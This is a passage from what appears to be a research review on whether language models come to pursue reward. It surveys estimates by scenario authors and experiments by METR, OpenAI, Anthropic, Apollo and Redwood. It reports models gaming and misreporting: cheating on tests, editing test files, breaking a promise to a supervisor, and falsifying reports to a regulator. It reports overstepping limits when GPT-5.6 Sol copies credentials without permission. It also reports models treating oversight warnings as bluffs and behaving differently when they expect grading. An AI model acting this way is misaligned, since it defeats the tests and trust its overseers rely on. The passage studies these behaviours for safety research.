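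| What Agent-3 pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or that are useful for many goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
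| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted mixture of goals | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Three people who worked on the same scenario gave estimates for reward that differ by a factor of ten. Kokotajlo's 50% is close to the figures Christiano and Cotra gave in the exchange with Ngo, but it allows for other important goals alongside reward. All three contributors to the scenario think it very likely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might do whatever earns reinforcement unless its specification clearly forbids it. Such a system could follow the specification in every obvious test and still seek reward in ambiguous cases.

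### Observations that would settle the disagreements

Most of these disagreements are about what networks learn, so experiments could help resolve them. Below, "choosing reward" means preferring to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, which is how Turner defines a reward optimiser.

| Question | Result that would support the reward goal | Result that would count against it |
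|---|---|---|
| Does the network use predicted reward to choose actions? | Changing its internal prediction of reward changes its actions, even when its beliefs about the task stay the same | Only changes to its beliefs about the task matter |
| Do earlier goals persist once a system understands reward? | With further training, systems that used to choose the task start choosing reward | They keep choosing the task |
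| Do grading errors teach a general goal? | Systems that exploited some errors also choose reward in unfamiliar situations | They exploit only errors like the ones they met in training |
| Does a wide range of tasks favour reward? | With the same rate of errors, systems trained on more kinds of task choose reward more often | The number of kinds makes no difference |
| Does the motive come from text about AI? | It appears even in models that never read such text | It disappears when developers remove the text |

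The last question is where the motive comes from. If the motive disappeared in models trained without the text, reinforcement alone wouldn't explain it, though the reward goal could still be common in models trained on ordinary data.

Turner has said that to prove his prediction wrong, a published experiment would have to show a system choosing reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, after standard reinforcement learning and without instructions to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, so finding an unintended way to pass a test wouldn't count. This is a stricter standard than premise 5 needs, because a system could have reward as its goal but no opportunity to tamper with the signal.

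A model's written reasoning may not settle these questions. If the model writes that an action will get a high reward, it may want the reward, want something the reward will help it achieve, or mean that the action will do the task well. Developers would have to offer it choices in which these motives lead to different actions.

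## Evidence from trained models

A model's goal could be the outcome its designers want, a favourable verdict from the grader or a high recorded reward. An experiment can show which goal the model has only if each one favours a different action, the model can predict which action serves each goal, and it can take any of those actions.

Suppose a grader runs tests on a model's program, and one test is wrong, so a correct program fails. The model can submit the correct program anyway, or add a special case that returns the wrong answer the test requires.

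| What drives the model | It knows only that a test is wrong | It learns that the grader prefers an honest failure | It learns that the update ignores the grader and uses another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the user a correct program | Correct program | Correct program | Correct program |
| Making the tests pass | Special case | Special case | Special case |
| A habit of adding special cases | Special case | Special case | Special case |
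| A good verdict from the grader | Special case | Correct program | Whatever the grader prefers |
| The reward goal | Special case | Correct program | Whatever raises the other number |

Four of the five motives lead to the special case when the model knows only that the test is wrong, so cheating on tests is weak evidence for a reward goal. Changing what the model believes about its grader separates goals about reward from habits and from the goal of finishing the task. Separating the reward goal from the goal of pleasing the grader also requires changing what the model believes about the update.

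Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor in deployment, so reward-seeking in this sense is broader than the reward goal.

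### Cheating on tests

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

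The cheating was common enough to make the main measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

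A fixed habit of adding special cases would not produce a search for hidden tests, so the model must have considered how its work would be scored. But a model that wanted to finish the task might also search for the hidden tests, because they define what counts as finished. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a separate cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how it was scored, which also fits both a goal of finishing the task and a goal of getting reward.

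OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes misbehaviour that is better explained by a goal of finishing the task than by a goal over the reward signal. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read its files. The model searched for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine without permission and restarted the job. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness to complete the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

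### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Even when a model cheats, its training may not have rewarded cheating. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) used coding problems that each included an incorrect test. The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It cheated in 28% of its answers. They then selected 146 honest answers and trained the model to reproduce them and their reasoning, without those instructions in the prompt.

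The trained model cheated more often than before on new problems from the same collection. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, the same honest answers made it cheat less.

The reasoning in the training examples seems to explain this result. In one example, the program should return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly requires 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model notices the mistake, considers a workaround, and then writes the correct program. Half of the reasoning passages mention the tests, 32% include an intention to pass them, and 20% identify a test as wrong. Training on these passages taught the model to think about passing the tests without being asked, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

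Turner, who supervised the project, thinks the result supports his view that training strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action. The support is limited because the researchers trained the model to copy whole answers, including the reasoning. A participant in the discussion points out that this does not show that training strengthens the internal computation behind an output, because a network might learn to produce the same output in some easier way. The researchers agree that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a useful check.

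The effect also depends on how often a model cheats to begin with. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already cheated a lot. Training them on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers reduced their cheating, but training with the original prompt reduced it more. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) examined models that learned to cheat for reward. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, training on overt cheating made models behave worse in unrelated situations, and telling them during training that cheating was acceptable partly prevented this. Since cheating earns the same reward with or without that permission, what a model learns from it seems to depend on how the model understands the action as well as on the reward.

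### Models that reason about their graders

Some models write about their graders while working out what to do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define metagaming as reasoning that goes beyond the situation described in the task to consider feedback or oversight. In the version published by OpenAI, they report that metagaming increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games during part of the reinforcement learning that produced the model o3. That part of the training was for capabilities and came before any safety training.

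The OpenAI system card reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model searched Sol's reasoning for metagaming and found very little in simulated everyday use, but much more in some tests, particularly those with impossible coding tasks. During training, metagaming appeared to increase slightly overall, with large differences between sets of tasks. A model that thinks about graders mainly when it expects to be graded could behave differently in tests and in ordinary use.

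However, thinking about a grader doesn't show that a model wants the grader's approval. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical reply to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, quotes their statement that the rate of observed successful reward hacking in training remained very low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that isn't harmful in itself.

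Written reasoning can also leave out part of the behaviour. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 saved during training wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, a model aimed its action at the grader without writing about graders.

Researchers can look inside the network for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on, and that this difference grows during training.

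Anthropic also suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was influencing what the model did. That is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning. But suppressing the representation could also remove information about what the task requires, which would lower the reward of a model whose only goal was to do the task well.

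### Hints about reward

A simple way to test whether a model follows its instructions or pursues reward is to tell it that the grader rewards something different from what the instructions specify. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the model has to output a number. The instructions specify one kind of number, and a hint indicates that a different kind will earn reward. The paper compares early and late versions from o3's capability training with the released model.

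The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3, and this held when the researchers reworded the instructions. It even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable. It still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did.

The model's reasoning makes these results hard to interpret. It sometimes decided that the warning about human review was a bluff. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a participant says the model often argues itself into believing that the developers really wanted the misaligned action. If it sincerely believes this, it may be misreading the instructions instead of defying them.

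Models can also recognise a conflict between user and grader as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model sides with users because it predicts that graders will reward that choice. In another example, GPT-5.5 identifies the contrast between user and grader as a test and writes the code that the user prefers. A model whose only goal is a good verdict can therefore appear to have the goal of serving its users.

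### Changing beliefs without a prompt

To avoid revealing the test, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of documents they had produced, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from a fictional world in which graders reward a certain style of code. A model trained this way may act as if the claim were true, even though the claim does not appear in the prompt. The documents describe what graders and others prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because a model might imitate such an example.

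In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had already taught a model about the preferences of reward models in a similar way, and found that it then behaved accordingly. But teaching a model only what graders prefer leaves its goal ambiguous. If it learns that graders like a certain style, it may conclude that users like it too and adopt the style to please the users.

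A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. Suppose the log-odds that a model uses a comprehension are

z = b + g·s_G + d·s_D

where b is its usual tendency, s_G is +1 if it believes the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the grader prefers loops, and s_D is the same for the developer. The weights g and d measure how much the model cares about each. Take a model that cares only about the developer, with g = 0 and d = 1. If documents about the grader also move its belief about the developer by 90% as much, reversing the grader's preference changes z by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The model then appears to follow a grader it doesn't care about.

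Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between them is

Δ = 2(g − d)

which is −2 in this example and correctly shows that the developer matters more. Using log-odds also makes it possible to compare styles that a model uses at different rates. A rise from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does a rise from 90% to 96.4%.

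The researchers first tried the method on copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Documents about only one party did not reveal whom a copy had learned to please. For example, one copy trained to please the leadership was given a document in which EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would support EU law and switched to comprehensions. When the parties had opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of the three copies had learned to please on short Python tasks. Swapping the grader's and users' preferences, for instance, changed the grader-trained copy's use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

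The results were less clear on three other sets of coding tasks, where the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this copy had learned its goal less thoroughly, and that gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader to begin with. This is plausible, but the method has still not been fully reliable even on models with a known goal.

### How o3 changed during training

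Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its capability training. They tested three choices of coding style with every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control, based on a fictional regulation that they expected to matter least. For each combination of style and pairing, they trained one copy on each of two opposite sets of documents, which made 36 copies of each version, or 144 in total.

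Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three parties between the early and late versions. The pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. If the change had come only from users and leadership losing influence over o3, their advantage over EU law should have shrunk too. The grader's gain was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers don't know why, but the model may have recalled the documents less often in some settings.

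A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also ran a test with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool, and it could complete the coding task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

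| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task completed | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

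Neither a fixed habit nor a simple goal of completing the task explains the late version's results, since both would lead it to break the promise even when the grader wanted honesty. A firm commitment to honesty would keep the rate of promise-breaking low whatever the grader wanted. Obedience to the leadership would produce the opposite pattern, because the leadership wanted the task completed when the grader wanted honesty.

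Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader wanted the task completed. Its behaviour changed mainly after reading that the grader wanted honesty. The early version broke the promise less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, so the difference between the percentages is more informative than the individual percentages.

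### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research provided two more models for the study, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that it had trained on coding tasks scored by tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. If editing the test files were only a habit, learning that graders like list comprehensions should not change how the models write lists.

| Model | Average shift towards the grader's preference before this training | After |
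|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 |

These averages cover the choice between comprehensions and loops on short tasks, in conflicts between the grader and each of the other parties. The increase in gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain as a habit of editing tests, because none of the documents mention it. The model seems to have learned something more general about satisfying graders.

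Kimi K2.5 also edited test files, but it was far less sensitive than gpt-oss-120b to the grader's preferences about code, which shows why cheating is a poor guide to motive. Redwood Research had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and wrote about it more openly. Part of the difference may come from the documents, since they concern OpenAI and might have less effect on a model from another company.

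### Which goals the evidence supports

The experiments give fairly strong evidence that the gpt-oss-120b model trained to cheat and the late version of o3 often put the grader's preferences above those of users and developers. The evidence comes mostly from short coding tasks, and the finding that reward-seeking grows during training rests on a single training run. The researchers also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, so if another model showed no effect, it might not seek reward, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs.

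The evidence is weaker for models that people use. Of the two unmodified models in the study, gpt-oss-120b clearly favoured the grader on short tasks and Kimi K2.5 barely did. The released o3 followed hints about reward less often than the late training version, and participants in the discussion of the toy environment disagree about why. One thinks safety training mostly changed the model for the right reasons. A researcher who worked on the experiments replies that o3 also learned to recognise tests of its alignment and still cheats in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol cheats and reasons about graders, but OpenAI's and METR's findings don't show whether it would choose a good score over a finished task.

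None of these experiments separates the grader's verdict from the value used in the training update. For o3 and gpt-oss-120b, the documents changed the models' beliefs about what the grader likes, but the grader remained the source of reward. The results therefore support a goal of pleasing whoever grades at least as well as they support the reward goal. Researchers could extend the method with documents saying that training uses some number other than the grader's score. A model with the reward goal would then try to raise that number even if doing so led to a worse verdict.

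Tampering with the score would be more direct evidence of a goal beyond the grader's approval. The small agents in REALab learned to tamper, but they had no general understanding of their training. Højmark and colleagues say that a reward-seeking model might try to seize control of the reward process, and cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward tampering in language models. Their own experiments gave the models a choice about honesty and coding style, so they can't show whether the models would try to seize that control.

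The results also do not meet Turner's test of whether a model chooses reward over its task and tampers to get it. When the late version of o3 believed the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise and left the task unfinished 91% of the time. But the early version did the same 76% of the time, although it paid much less attention to the grader. So a high rate of unfinished tasks can come partly from honesty.

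Finally, the experiments don't show whether a model wants a good verdict for its own sake or as a means to some later aim. One participant in the discussion of the toy environment thinks a model with a later aim would hide its interest in reward, so openly following the hint suggests the model cares about reward in the current episode. The researcher replies that misbehaviour this minor rarely delays a model's release, so a model with longer-term aims would have little reason to hide it. Such a model might also have learned to pursue reward out of habit, without thinking about its longer-term aims each time.
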